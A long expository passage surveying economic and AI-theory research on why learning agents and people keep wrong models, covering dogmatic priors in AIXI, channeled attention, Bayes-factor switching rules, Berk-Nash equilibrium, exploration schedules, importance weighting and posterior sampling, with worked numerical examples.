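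Leike and Hutter prove the general result in their Theorem 7. For any computable policy π and any positive ε, there is a prior under which the next action of π is the only optimal one, provided that the agent has followed π so far and expects a future reward above ε from continuing. The agent departs from π only if the reward it expects from π falls so low that it has little to lose, which for ε = 0.1 means 0.091 or less.

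If π is the policy of always playing safe in the running example, AIXI soon learns to expect about 0.5 a round, so it stays with π and never discovers that the risky action yields 0.7. A much less extreme prior would have the same effect, since even if hell had only 53% of the weight, departing from π would be worth at most 0.47, which is less than 0.5.

This is an existence proof that uses a prior designed to cause trouble, so it doesn't show that an agent with a sensible prior would behave so badly. But theorists have no agreed way to identify sensible priors, and Leike and Hutter conclude that any claim that AIXI is optimal is relative to the choice of Turing machine. A system that only predicts a sequence doesn't have this problem. Changing the machine changes its number of errors by no more than a constant, because the next item arrives whatever the system believes. AIXI learns to predict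 the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it never takes. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as one remedy.

### Evidence that the agent ignores

If a display showed after every round what reward the risky action would have produced, an agent that was certain of A would have no reason to read it.

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, developed a theory of errors that persist in this way. They assume that people can observe the results of options they didn't choose, so missing data can't explain a failure to learn. They also consider only mistakes that a person who paid full attention would eventually discover. Their definitions rest on what the person's own model implies about the value of information:

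- **Sufficient attentional strategy:** a way of filtering information, and acting on what is left, that the person expects to do no worse than any other. It is minimal if the person couldn't ignore anything more without expecting to lose by it.
- **Attentional stability:** a model is unstable relative to an alternative if the Bayes factor in favour of the alternative can grow without limit when the person counts only the data they notice. Otherwise it is stable.

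The main example is a patient who keeps buying a useless cold medicine. Suppose she recovers quickly from half of her colds with or without it, but is certain that without it she would recover quickly from only 20%. She is unsure how well the medicine works, so she keeps track of the colds she treats and correctly learns that half clear up quickly. She concludes that the medicine adds 30 percentage points to her chance of a quick recovery, and she keeps buying it. In the formal version, she also has an acquaintance who makes the opposite choice every time and recovers just as fast. She could discover her mistake by keeping track of the untreated colds too, but she doesn't because she is already certain of the 20% figure.

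Better records don't solve the problem. Schwartzstein assumed in an earlier paper, *Selective Attention and Learning*, that people can't later recall what they didn't attend to at the time. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that a stable error remains stable even if the person can consult a complete archive before every decision. The same applies to a machine that logs everything if its active model determines which parts of the log it reads.

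The theory exaggerates how much people can ignore. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues admit that anyone would notice a mushroom cloud on the horizon, even if their model didn't allow for one. But in one experiment they cite, many experienced radiologists checking lung scans for nodules overlooked a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Eye-tracking showed that some had looked straight at it. Patterns that build up slowly over many observations, such as the recovery rate from untreated colds, are probably even easier to miss.

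### Which errors last

People sometimes discover an error in their model by accident, when data they are following for another reason don't fit it. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this incidental learning. They give the example of a bagel seller who tracks total profits, partly for tax purposes. If the seller is wrong about demand at the current price, profits will eventually differ from what the seller expects. If the seller is wrong only about demand at some other price, profits will always match expectations. The economist Steven Levitt studied data from a real bagel seller, also a trained economist, and found that the seller baked sensible quantities but persistently charged the wrong price.

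Uncertainty makes incidental learning more likely. Suppose the patient had been unsure whether she recovered quickly from an eighth or a quarter of untreated colds. Both figures are wrong, but she might have had a reason to count, and counting would have shown her that the true figure was about half. If she is certain that she never recovers quickly without medicine, she has no reason to count, so this larger error can last longer.

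Models that neglect something relevant also tend to outlast over-elaborate ones, so an active model that is too simple should be harder to replace than one that is too complicated. A person who doesn't realise that antibiotics are necessary for only some infections won't sort cases by type, and so won't see the relevant pattern. An over-elaborate model directs attention to more data than necessary, including data that can refute it. Someone who thinks a miracle oil might take ten years off their age, and wonders how often it works, will keep checking and find that it never does. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why finance still relies on a model that explains a share's return only by its sensitivity to the market, although data on other factors are plentiful.

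People decide what information to ignore based on how valuable they think it is, regardless of its true value. An error can therefore persist unnoticed no matter how much harm it does.

Delegation can make a model's errors harder to notice. Suppose a ride-hailing company's pricing algorithm assumes that demand falls smoothly as fares rise, but customers react sharply to a change from $14.99 to $15.00. Managers might notice this if they had to study demand themselves to set each fare, but if they accept the algorithm's prices, they never look at the figures that would reveal it. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that any error can persist when a person can delegate decisions to something that carries out the best strategy according to that person's mistaken model.

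The theory also explains why a less informed outsider may spot what an insider has missed. Suppose the bagel seller knows that demand is low and wrongly believes that this makes a low price best. A consultant shares the mistaken belief about prices but doesn't know whether demand is low or high. She has to study the sales figures to find out, and they fit neither case as she understands it. The seller had no reason to study them because he already knew that demand was low.

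A rival model can be useful in the same way even if it is false. Suppose the agent in the running example can see the display and has a third model, C, under which p = 0.6. The agent has a reason to read the display, because playing safe is best under A and taking the risk is best under C. In the long run it will count about seven successes in every ten rounds, which fits neither model. If the agent had discarded C in advance because it is false, it would not have had this reason to count.

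### Seaweed farmers and a laboratory test

*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) tested the attention theory on seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later. They had done this for 18 years on average. Of the 489 farmers in the survey, 86% couldn't say how big their pods usually were, and 87% wouldn't guess the best size. But nearly all could state the distance between their lines.

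The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. In one group of 65, each farmer cut pods as usual and the researchers sorted them into small, medium and large before planting. In the other group of 52, they planted pods from a wider range of set weights and also compared two spacings. They used the harvests to estimate how much each farmer could gain by changing pod size:

| Change in pod size | Median estimated gain in income |
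|---|---|
| From the farmer's average to the best of the sizes already in use | 7.06% |
| From the worst to the best of the sizes already in use | 23.3% |
| From the farmer's average to the best in the wider range | 37.87% |

The income figures are projections that assume constant prices and no other changes in method. A lack of experiments does not easily explain why the farmers had missed the first two gains, because their careless cutting had been producing pods of all these sizes at every harvest. The larger gain in the wider range suggests that they also experimented too little. Spacing, which the farmers did pay attention to, was already about right. The better distance was 15 cm for 80% of them, and most were using it.

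The farmers had helped with the trials and had seen all the raw results, yet a first follow-up found no significant change in their pod sizes. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table showing which size had earned the most on his own plot, and talked him through it. About two months later, the farmers in the trials were using pods about 7 g heavier than before the trials, relative to a control group. The average pod weighed 106 g at the start.

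The evidence for that 7 g is fairly weak. The figure is significant only at the 10% level, and its p-value rises to 0.14 when the analysis allows for fixed differences between farmers. The evidence for the difference between the two follow-ups is stronger, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.015 in the same two analyses.

There are possible explanations other than attention. The farmers may have just followed advice, although only about 10% had said beforehand that they would change their methods if the government or a charity recommended it. They may also have watched the trials closely but failed to work out the averages for some 300 pods. But a farmer who can't say how big his pods are probably hasn't been watching their size very closely, and Hanna and colleagues had predicted from the survey which of his decisions would be poor.

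Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, used a laboratory experiment to test more cleanly whether false certainty stops people from learning. They studied base-rate neglect, such as ignoring how rare a disease is after testing positive for it. In the blood-test example earlier, someone making this mistake would put the chance of having the disease at 0.95 instead of 0.33. One group of participants received all the information needed to solve a problem of this type, and most began with the usual mistake. A control group didn't get all the figures and had to learn from experience. Both groups then received extensive feedback.

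In a 2020 draft of the paper, Esponda and colleagues reported that the better-informed group did worse. After 200 rounds, its members' beliefs were still further from the correct answer than the control group's. Their explanation is that a wrong mental model makes people confident in their first answer, so they engage less with the feedback. Like the seller and the consultant, this group had less reason to examine the feedback because it knew more.

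### Would a small doubt be enough?

The patient in the cold-medicine example gives the truth a probability of exactly zero. The theory implies that she would eventually notice her mistake if she gave it even a tiny probability, because the information would then have some value to her and attending to it takes almost no effort. The result may seem to depend on an unrealistic degree of certainty.

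Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They think that people sometimes neglect a possibility completely. They also point out that the theory pairs this extreme assumption with one that favours learning, that people attend fully to anything that might ever prove useful. In reality attention takes effort, and however little it takes, a small enough doubt won't make people look. They intend the two assumptions together as a simple stand-in for that more realistic case.

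The model in Hanna and colleagues supports this reply. Its farmer gives every aspect of farming some chance of being important, and monitoring each one takes him a little effort. If he thinks it sufficiently unlikely that pod size matters, he never monitors it, and his losses can far outweigh the effort he saves.

The running example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the agent gives B a probability of 0.001 and has 100 rounds left. If B is correct, switching to the risky action gains 0.2 a round, or 20 in total. But by the agent's own estimate, reading the display is worth at most 0.001 × 20 = 0.02, so it won't read the display if doing so would reduce its reward by more than that. The objection is stronger against an agent with more rounds left. With a million rounds, the same doubt would make reading the display worth up to 200.

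## Rules for switching models

Suppose the agent in the running example does read the display, so while it plays safe, it sees the payoff the risky action would have given each round. Evidence against model A now builds up, and the agent needs a rule for when to act on it. The rule must specify what triggers a review and what the agent compares the active model with, which could be a rival model, the data alone, or the payoffs of other models.

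### A threshold for the Bayes factor

The agent in Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) checks the Bayes factor in favour of a rival model after every observation. It switches to the rival when the Bayes factor rises above a threshold α, and switches back if it later falls below 1/α. Ba notes that the statisticians Kass and Raftery recommend a threshold of 20 as a standard for "strong evidence".

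If B is correct, each outcome on the display adds an average of 0.7 × ln(7/3) + 0.3 × ln(3/7) = 0.34 to the logarithm of the Bayes factor. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the switch should take about nine rounds. The exact average is ten rounds because the Bayes factor moves in jumps. A success and a failure cancel out, so the Bayes factor passes 20 only when successes lead failures by four.

A lower threshold lets the agent switch sooner but makes a mistaken switch more likely. Suppose there is no display, B is correct and B is already in control. The agent takes the risky action every round, and a run of bad luck could push the Bayes factor in favour of A past the threshold. The agent would then play safe, stop getting evidence and never switch back.

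| Threshold | Lead needed | Average rounds for B to replace A, with the display | Chance that A replaces B for good, without the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 43% |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 18% |
| 20 | 4 | 10 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 6 | 15 | 0.6% |

Ba makes the same point about switching rules in general. Lowering the threshold helps an agent leave a wrong model, but it also makes the agent more likely to abandon a correct one and get stuck with a wrong one. In this example, a threshold of 20 looks like a good choice because it takes only a few extra rounds and avoids most of the permanent mistakes.

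### When a wrong model can persist

A and B each make a single prediction about the risky action, but most models in Ba's theory contain an unknown quantity, called a parameter, and a prior over its possible values. The agent learns about the parameter using Bayes' rule while it uses the model. To calculate the Bayes factor, it averages each model's likelihood over that model's original prior.

A model persists against a rival if there is a positive probability that the agent eventually settles on the model for good. Requiring certainty would be too strict, because every model has some similar rival that could permanently replace it after a lucky run of data (Ba 2025, *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"*). A model is globally robust at a given prior if it persists against every possible rival, including one that contains only the truth.

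A wrong model can meet this standard even though the agent collects data for ever. Ba proves that a model is globally robust for at least one prior exactly when it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model could settle into. In such an equilibrium, the model predicts the results of the agent's own actions as well as the true model does, so a rival can fit the data better only by chance. The probability that any one rival's Bayes factor against the true model ever exceeds the threshold α is at most 1/α, or 5% when α is 20. An agent that starts with beliefs close enough to the equilibrium may therefore never switch.

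A model with no such equilibrium keeps making errors that a correct rival doesn't make, so the agent eventually abandons it at any threshold.

The version of the paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026 keeps this conclusion. Ba writes that wrong models can persist against any rival, "including the true model", even with infinite data. In the abstract, Ba adds that simple wrong models with entrenched priors can be more robust than complex correct ones.

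Even if a model has a suitable equilibrium, the agent may not be able to reach it from every prior. In one of Ba's examples, an agent chooses between two tasks, each of which succeeds half the time. Under the agent's model, the first task succeeds 50% of the time if the agent is lucky by nature and 30% if it isn't, while the second succeeds 40% of the time either way. The agent starts out unsure about its luck, and the rival model is correct. Doing the first task while believing in good luck is a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent would need successes on the first task to become convinced that it is lucky, but with a switching threshold of 1.1, a single success raises the Bayes factor for the rival to 1.25, and the agent switches. After a failure, it decides that it is probably unlucky and moves to the second task, where its model says luck makes no difference. The model underestimates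 that task's success rate, so the agent eventually abandons the model in this case too.

### Small steps and restricted rivals

Ba shows that an agent that considers only slight changes to its model is no more likely to keep a wrong one than an agent that considers large changes, provided the slight changes can go in any direction. If every prediction of a wrong model is moved 1% of the way towards the truth, the new model fits better wherever the original was wrong, so it will eventually replace the original. A model that would be replaced by a very different one would therefore also be replaced by some slightly changed version of itself.

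People usually restrict their amendments, though. Ba gives the example of an investor who assumes that all shares have the same average return and that their returns are uncorrelated. She may ask whether the market is more volatile than she thought without questioning those assumptions. Her model then has to outperform only models that share them, and it can persist even though it doesn't fit the data perfectly.

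To analyse such cases, Ba uses Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept that Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. It relies on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's predictions q are from the true probabilities q*:

D(q* ‖ q) = Σ q*(y) × ln(q*(y) / q(y))

This is the average amount that each observation y adds to the logarithm of the Bayes factor in favour of the truth. The figure of 0.34 above is the divergence between B, when B is true, and A. A Berk-Nash equilibrium consists of a way of acting and a belief that meet two conditions:

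1. The actions have the highest expected payoff under the belief.
2. The belief gives probability only to the parameter values with the smallest divergence, averaged over the actions the agent takes.

A self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the divergence is zero. Suppose instead that the agent's model allows only p = 0.6 or p = 0.9 for the risky action, and the true value is 0.7. The agent takes the risky action, comes to believe that p = 0.6, and keeps taking the risky action. This is a Berk-Nash equilibrium with a divergence of about 0.02.

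If the agent also considers B, it will eventually switch to B, because even 0.02 a round adds up. The agent gains nothing from the switch, since it was already taking the better action. Without a display, the same agent would never replace A, and so loses 0.2 every round. So a rule based on fit can remove a harmless error and leave a harmful one in place.

### Pessimists and the overconfident

Ba's theorem explains why the pessimistic investors mentioned earlier can keep their model no matter which rival models they consider. Staying out of the market is a self-confirming equilibrium for them, while extreme optimists have no such equilibrium.

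Overconfidence works in a similar way but less obviously. In Ba's example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, and average sales are (effort + talent) × demand. Effort costs effort × (effort + 0.5). The artist's talent is really 1 and demand is really 2, which makes an effort of 1 best. The artist is certain of a wrong figure for talent and uses the sales to work out demand:

| Believed talent | Effort | Average sales | Demand that would explain them | Best effort at that demand |
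|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (overconfident) | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 (overconfident) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (underconfident) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 (underconfident) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The overconfident artist blames disappointing sales on weak demand and stops trying. Sales then match the artist's model exactly, so a rival model with the correct talent can't explain them any better. The underconfident artist credits good sales to strong demand and works harder, but then the estimate of demand falls and so does the effort. Effort moves back and forth between 1 and 2, no single estimate of demand explains all the sales, and the correct model eventually replaces the artist's.

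Ba extends the result to a broader class of problems in which effort is more productive when outside conditions are good but no more productive for more talented people. In these problems, any degree of overconfidence can persist against similar rival models, while underconfidence can persist only within certain separate ranges. Ba suggests this may help explain why overconfidence is more common, without assuming that people enjoy flattering beliefs about themselves. The simpler explanation that people do enjoy such beliefs also fits the pattern.

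The result also depends on the feedback people get. In the 2022 draft, Ba considers an overconfident worker who receives regular performance reviews that measure ability separately from the team's output. The worker's model then has no self-confirming equilibrium, because no belief about teammates can explain the reviews.

### Why a persistent model needs a tight prior

A model can have a suitable equilibrium and still be replaced if its prior is too spread out. Ba shows this with a model that gives a task a success rate of either 50% or 30%, when the truth is 50%. After enough trials, the 30% rate contributes almost nothing to the model's likelihood, which is then roughly the prior probability of the 50% rate times the likelihood under the truth. If that prior probability is 0.04, the Bayes factor in favour of the truth approaches 1/0.04 = 25. An agent with a threshold of 20 will therefore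 drop the model, even though it includes the true rate.

The general condition is equally simple. Leaving aside models with dead ends like the one in the luck example, a model is globally robust at a given prior if and only if it has a suitable self-confirming equilibrium and

(prior probability of the parameter values that support such equilibria) × α ≥ 1

Those values need a combined prior probability of at least 5% with a threshold of 20, and at least 50% with a threshold of 2. A tight prior helps protect a model from being replaced because it puts little probability on values that the data will rule out. Ba concludes that persuaders should propose a new model early, before the listener's beliefs become entrenched.

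A simple wrong model can satisfy this condition more easily than a correct one. Ba imagines a world in which half of all news stories favour the left and half favour the right. A left-wing outlet reports 60% left-friendly stories, a neutral one 50% and a right-wing one 40%. The correct model allows for a left-leaning, balanced or right-leaning world and includes the true slant of each outlet. The wrong model allows only for the two extremes and underestimates the slant. Someone who uses the wrong model, believes the world leans left and reads the left-wing outlet expects 60% left-friendly stories and sees 60%. Someone who uses it, believes the world leans right and reads the right-wing outlet also sees the share they expect.

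Both possibilities in the wrong model therefore support an equilibrium, so that model is globally robust at every prior. In the correct model, only the balanced world supports one. If a reader starts with the correct model, gives each of the three worlds a probability of 1/3 and has a threshold below 3, the reader has a positive probability of switching to the wrong model, keeping it forever and becoming partisan in a direction that depends on chance. Ba later proved that the probability of this switch approaches 1 as the reader's prior approaches certainty in one of the extreme worlds.

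These results depend on how the Bayes factor treats complexity. Suppose an agent instead judged each model by its best-fitting parameter value. A larger rival that contains the active model would then always fit at least as well, so an agent that switched to it would never switch back. Ba proves that if rivals can be arbitrarily complex, no model is globally robust under this rule, whatever the threshold. Even the true model would be replaced by a rival flexible enough to fit the noise.

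In Ba's main theory, the penalty for complexity is limited because each model has a finite number of parameter values. The penalty can grow without limit when the values form a continuum. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* considers an agent that uses Ba's switching rule in this setting. If two models are both correct and the agent's actions don't affect the data, the agent settles on the model with the smaller learning coefficient. This coefficient is half the number of parameters in ordinary models, but it can be smaller in models where many parameter values give the same predictions.

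Suppose the agent watching the display starts with a model in which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This model is correct, since it includes the true value, 0.7, but B is also correct and has nothing to estimate. The Bayes factor in favour of B grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and typically passes 20 after about 530 rounds. A higher threshold delays the switch but can't prevent it. The switch does little harm here, because by then the agent would choose the risky action under either model.

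### Too many rivals

An agent can replace the true model with a worse one if it considers enough rivals at once. In a version of Ba's example, an agent with a threshold of 20 rolls a fair 22-sided die. It loses 22 if the die lands on 1 and nothing otherwise. It can roll the ordinary way for free or a special way for a small fee, but the method doesn't affect the result. The agent starts with the true model, so it rolls for free.

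The agent also has 22 rival models, one for each side. Each rival gives its own side a very high probability on a free roll and gives the correct probabilities for special rolls. Whatever the first roll is, one rival gave that result a probability of at least about 21/22, compared with 1/22 under the true model, so the Bayes factor is about 21 and the agent switches to that rival. Every rival also overestimates the chance of rolling a 1 for free, so the agent now pays for special rolls. All the models give the same probabilities for special rolls, so the Bayes factors stop changing and the agent pays the fee for ever.

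A high enough threshold prevents this from being inevitable. If the agent considers at most K rivals and the threshold α is greater than K, Ba's main result holds again. Each rival has at most a 1/α chance of ever beating the truth by luck, so the chance that any of them does is at most K/α. With five rivals and a threshold of 20, that chance is at most 25%. An agent should therefore raise its threshold as it adds rivals.

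Persuaders could exploit the same weakness. Other economists have shown that a persuader who has seen the data can persuade someone to abandon the true model. Ba points out that a persuader can also do this before any data arrive, by proposing enough models.

### Checking a model against the data alone

Ba's agent reviews its model only by comparing it with a rival. In *Learning and Model Validation* (2015), the economists Cho and Kasa gave their agent a specification test instead. The test checks whether the active model's predictions differ from the data by more than chance would explain. The agent uses the model while it passes and picks another when it fails. If the agent revises its estimates slowly enough, it ends up using one model almost all the time. According to Ba, the dominant model depends on how quickly each model converges to a self-confirming equilibrium.

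A specification test can reveal that something is wrong before anyone has thought of a better model, but it may also make the agent discard the best model it has. Repeated testing increases this risk. If a test wrongly rejects a correct model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false rejection in 50 independent tests is 92%. If the agent instead switches only when the Bayes factor in favor of a rival reaches 20, the chance that a given rival ever displaces the true model is at most 5%, however often the agent checks. Neither rule helps an agent that uses A without a display, since it never sees A fail.

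Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012) describes a rule triggered by surprise. The agent acts on one prior but keeps others in reserve, each with its own probability. If something happens that was sufficiently unlikely under the active prior, the agent updates the probabilities of all the priors and adopts the most probable one. Otherwise it updates the active prior as usual.

This trigger uses an absolute probability, while Ba's uses a ratio. As Ba points out, an agent that uses the ratio may keep its model after a very unlikely event if the event was also unlikely under the rival. The difference matters when the data are detailed. For example, a particular sequence of ten risky outcomes with seven successes has a probability of 0.000075 under A and 0.0022 under B, so it would count as a surprise under either model with a 1% cut-off. The broader event of getting at least seven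 successes has a probability of about 1% under A and 65% under B. A surprise rule therefore works well only if the agent groups outcomes into suitable events, and a model in control might influence how it groups them.

An agent can also respond to poor fit by becoming more cautious. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent that has a prior over several models but hedges because it fears that the correct one isn't among them. Its fear fades when a model explains past observations well and returns when evidence goes unexplained, so its behaviour can move in cycles. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* mentions a 2026 result by Fudenberg and Mudekereza that penalising complex models can stop these cycles.

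Averaging the models instead of switching between them can also let a worse model take over. In *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging* (2017), Cho and Kasa studied a forecaster who combines two models of an asset's price. One treats the underlying parameters as constant, which they are, and the other allows them to drift. The constant model would converge to the correct forecasts if the forecaster used it alone. But forecasts affect prices, so responding to drift that isn't there makes prices less stable. The drifting model then tracks prices better because of the instability it helped create, so it gradually gains weight and affects prices even more, until it drives out the constant model.

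### Selection by payoff

All these rules select models by how well they predict, whereas evolution and markets select partly by results. Ba contrasts the threshold rule with work by Fudenberg and Lanzani, in which a few members of a large population adopt an expanded version of the common model. The expanded model can fit the data better and still fail to spread because it leads to worse actions. Under Ba's rule, however, a model can survive against a rival that would earn more.

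*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) applies selection by payoff to games. People with different models meet in pairs and play. Of the beliefs their model allows, each person adopts the one that best fits the data and acts on it. The models then compete on the payoffs their users actually earn. A wrong model can win because it changes how other people behave.

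For example, suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. The price is 12 minus their total output. If both firms know this, each produces 4 and earns 16. Now suppose that under the first firm's model, the price can only be 15 minus total output, and that the second firm responds to the first firm's output. The first firm produces 6, the second cuts back to 3, and the price is 3. The first firm earns 18, although its model predicted a price of 6. A rule based on fit would soon replace that model, but selection by payoff would favour it.

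In the running example, if some agents in a population used A and others used B, selection by payoff would favour B because the agents using B would visibly earn more. A single agent that uses A without a display cannot make this comparison unless it gives B control for some rounds.

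## Letting rivals be tested

Without a display, an agent that uses model A can learn about the risky action only by taking it. The simplest solution is a forced trial: in a random 5% of rounds, the agent takes the risky action whatever A recommends. If B is correct, the Bayes factor takes nine or ten trials on average to pass a threshold of 20, or roughly 180 to 200 rounds. If A is correct, each trial loses an average of 0.2, so the policy loses an average of 0.01 a round for as long as it continues.

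The agent can limit this cost by making trials rarer over time:

| Chance of a trial in round t | Rounds until the agent can expect ten trials | Loss over a million rounds if A is correct and stays in control |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10,000 |
| 1/√t | 33 | 400 |
| 1/t | 12,400 | 2.9 |

If B is correct, the 1/t schedule loses more than it saves, because the agent loses almost 2,500 before its tenth trial. But trials at a fixed rate never stop causing some loss. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds fixed-rate random trials to Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that acts on predictions of its own future rewards. In the long run, the agent's behaviour comes close to optimal, with a remaining gap that depends on the trial rate.

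Single-round trials are also a poor test of a rival whose plan takes several steps. If the plan needs three unusual actions in a row and the agent has a 5% chance of trying each, it completes the plan about once in 8,000 attempts. A fair test would give the rival control for the whole plan.

### Reusing data from the active model

Once the agent has made some trials, it can estimate how well a rival would do without giving it control. This is off-policy evaluation, and a standard method is importance weighting:

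estimated value of rival = (1/n) × Σ [π(a_t) / b(a_t)] × r_t

Here b(a) is the agent's probability of choosing action a, π(a) is the rival's probability of choosing it, and r_t is the reward in round t. Actions that the rival would take more often count for more.

Suppose B is correct and the agent has played 1,000 rounds with 5% trials. It took the risky action 50 times, with 35 successes, and the safe action 950 times. The rival would take the risky action in half of all rounds, so risky rounds get a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and safe rounds a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.526. The estimate is (35 × 10 + 950 × 0.5 × 0.526) / 1,000 = 0.6, which is the rival's true value, although the rival was never in control.

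The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016), in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms*, point out that weighting by 1/p, where p is the probability of a choice, can turn a loss between 0 and 1 into one as large as 1/p. For a rival that always takes the risk, each success in the example counts 20 times. The standard error after 1,000 rounds is 0.12, about the same as from running the rival directly for 16 rounds.

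If the active policy never takes the risky action, b is 0 and there are no outcomes to reweight, so a better formula wouldn't help. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) illustrates the problem with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. An agent must choose permanently at the start between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display of random digits and colours. An agent that inspects can simulate everything it would have seen while playing, because it knows the display's rule and observes the alarm either way. An agent that plays can't simulate inspecting, because after any period of silence its records look the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. Any analysis of those records must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and in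 one of them it will be wrong at least half the time.

A bonus for novelty can discourage useful trials. Viteri and colleagues show that several such bonuses, including ones for rare or surprising observations, make it optimal to skip the inspection, because the display keeps producing surprises that reveal nothing about the alarm.

### Acting on a model drawn at random

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, goes back to a 1933 paper by Thompson. The agent picks one of its models at random according to their posterior probabilities and acts as if that model were true. An agent that gives B a probability of 0.4 takes the risky action 40% of the time, whereas an agent that averages the two models and considers only its next reward never takes it.

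The trials become rarer on their own if they go badly. If A is correct, a typical run of 25 trials has ten more failures than successes, and the agent loses about 5 in total. By then the probability of B has fallen to about 0.00014, so the agent runs another trial only about once in 7,000 rounds.

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that this method fixes AIXI's failure to explore. Their agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of its discounted future reward, then draws again. If the prior gives the true environment positive probability, the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position shrinks towards zero.

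For example, under the dogmatic prior described earlier with ε = 0.1, a sampling agent would draw an environment other than "hell" about once in eleven draws. It would then act in the way that is best for that environment, and the first time it departed from the policy, it would learn that "hell" isn't the real environment.

But if hell were real, the same agent would soon be in it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with their guarantee has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure. Once trapped, the agent counts as optimal because no action could improve its position. The guarantee also puts no limit on how long the agent can take to become optimal.

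Sampling can be wasteful even without traps. In a version of one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 other actions gives 1, and the rest give 0. The sampling agent tries about 50 actions before it finds the best one, losing about 50 in reward. An agent that always took the safe action would lose only 1 over 100 rounds.

Posterior sampling also ignores any action that is not the best choice under any model, however informative it is. Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) note in *Bayesian Online Model Selection* that specialised strategies can do far better when such an action, for example a costly inspection, reveals which of the others is best.

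*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) implements the same method, posterior sampling, with language models. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes the design, in which one model keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know, another draws a hypothesis from it, and a third chooses actions as if the hypothesis were true. In experiments, this kept the original method's efficient exploration. The summary matters because it serves as the posterior, and *Priors Matter* (2025) warns that a posterior that narrows too quickly leads to too little exploration.

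### When every model is wrong

These results assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers, a condition known as a grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this condition as challenging to meet for any non-trivial class of models, particularly when the environment contains other agents.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes posterior sampling with two models that may both be wrong. When the models recommend different actions, there are three main possibilities. If one model fits better whichever action the agent takes, the agent settles on that model. If each model fits better when the agent follows its recommendation, the agent settles on one of them, and which one depends on chance. If each model fits worse when the agent follows its recommendation,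 the agent never settles on either.

Their main example is a firm that misjudges how sensitive its customers are to price. Suppose one model predicts sales of 12 − price and the other predicts 8 − price. The first recommends a price of 6 and the second a price of 4. Two possible truths give opposite results:

| True sales | Price | First model predicts | Second model predicts | Actual sales | Closer model |
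|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 − 2 × price | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Second |
| 15 − 2 × price | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 | First |
| 7.5 − 0.5 × price | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4.5 | First |
| 7.5 − 0.5 × price | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.5 | Second |

In the first case, each price produces evidence for the other model. The firm switches between the two prices forever, charging each about half the time, although the lower price earns 28 a round and the higher one only 18. In the second case, each price produces evidence for the model that recommended it. The firm eventually settles on one price, and if that price is 4, the firm earns 22 a round instead of 27.

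Dai and colleagues expect that an agent with more than two models will less often cycle among all of them permanently and more often settle on one or a few. In the pricing example, the firm could avoid both problems by comparing the revenue it had earned at each price, which doesn't require a correct model of demand.

### Selecting among learners

Some rivals are learning algorithms that improve with practice. A selector then acts as a third-party judge that decides which learner gets each round. The usual measure of its performance is regret, the total expected reward that the agent gives up by not taking the best action every time:

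Regret(T) = T × μ* − Σ μ(a_t)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best action and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the action taken in round t. If B is correct, always playing safe has regret 0.2T. Good learners often achieve regret proportional to √T, so their average loss per round shrinks. For example, regret of exactly √T would average 0.01 per round after 10,000 rounds (100 in total) and 0.001 per round after a million (1,000 in total).

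The selector aims for the reward that the best learner would have earned if it had been chosen in every round. The obvious method, favouring whichever learner has earned the most so far, can miss this target because a learner's results depend on how much practice it gets. A learner that explores at first and excels later may stop being chosen before it has finished exploring, and then never catch up.

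Agarwal and colleagues proved that no selector can always get close to this target. They constructed two learners for which every selector's regret grows in proportion to T, even though one of the learners has constant regret when it runs alone. To exclude such cases, they required learners to be stable, meaning that their regret grows only moderately when they receive importance-weighted feedback.

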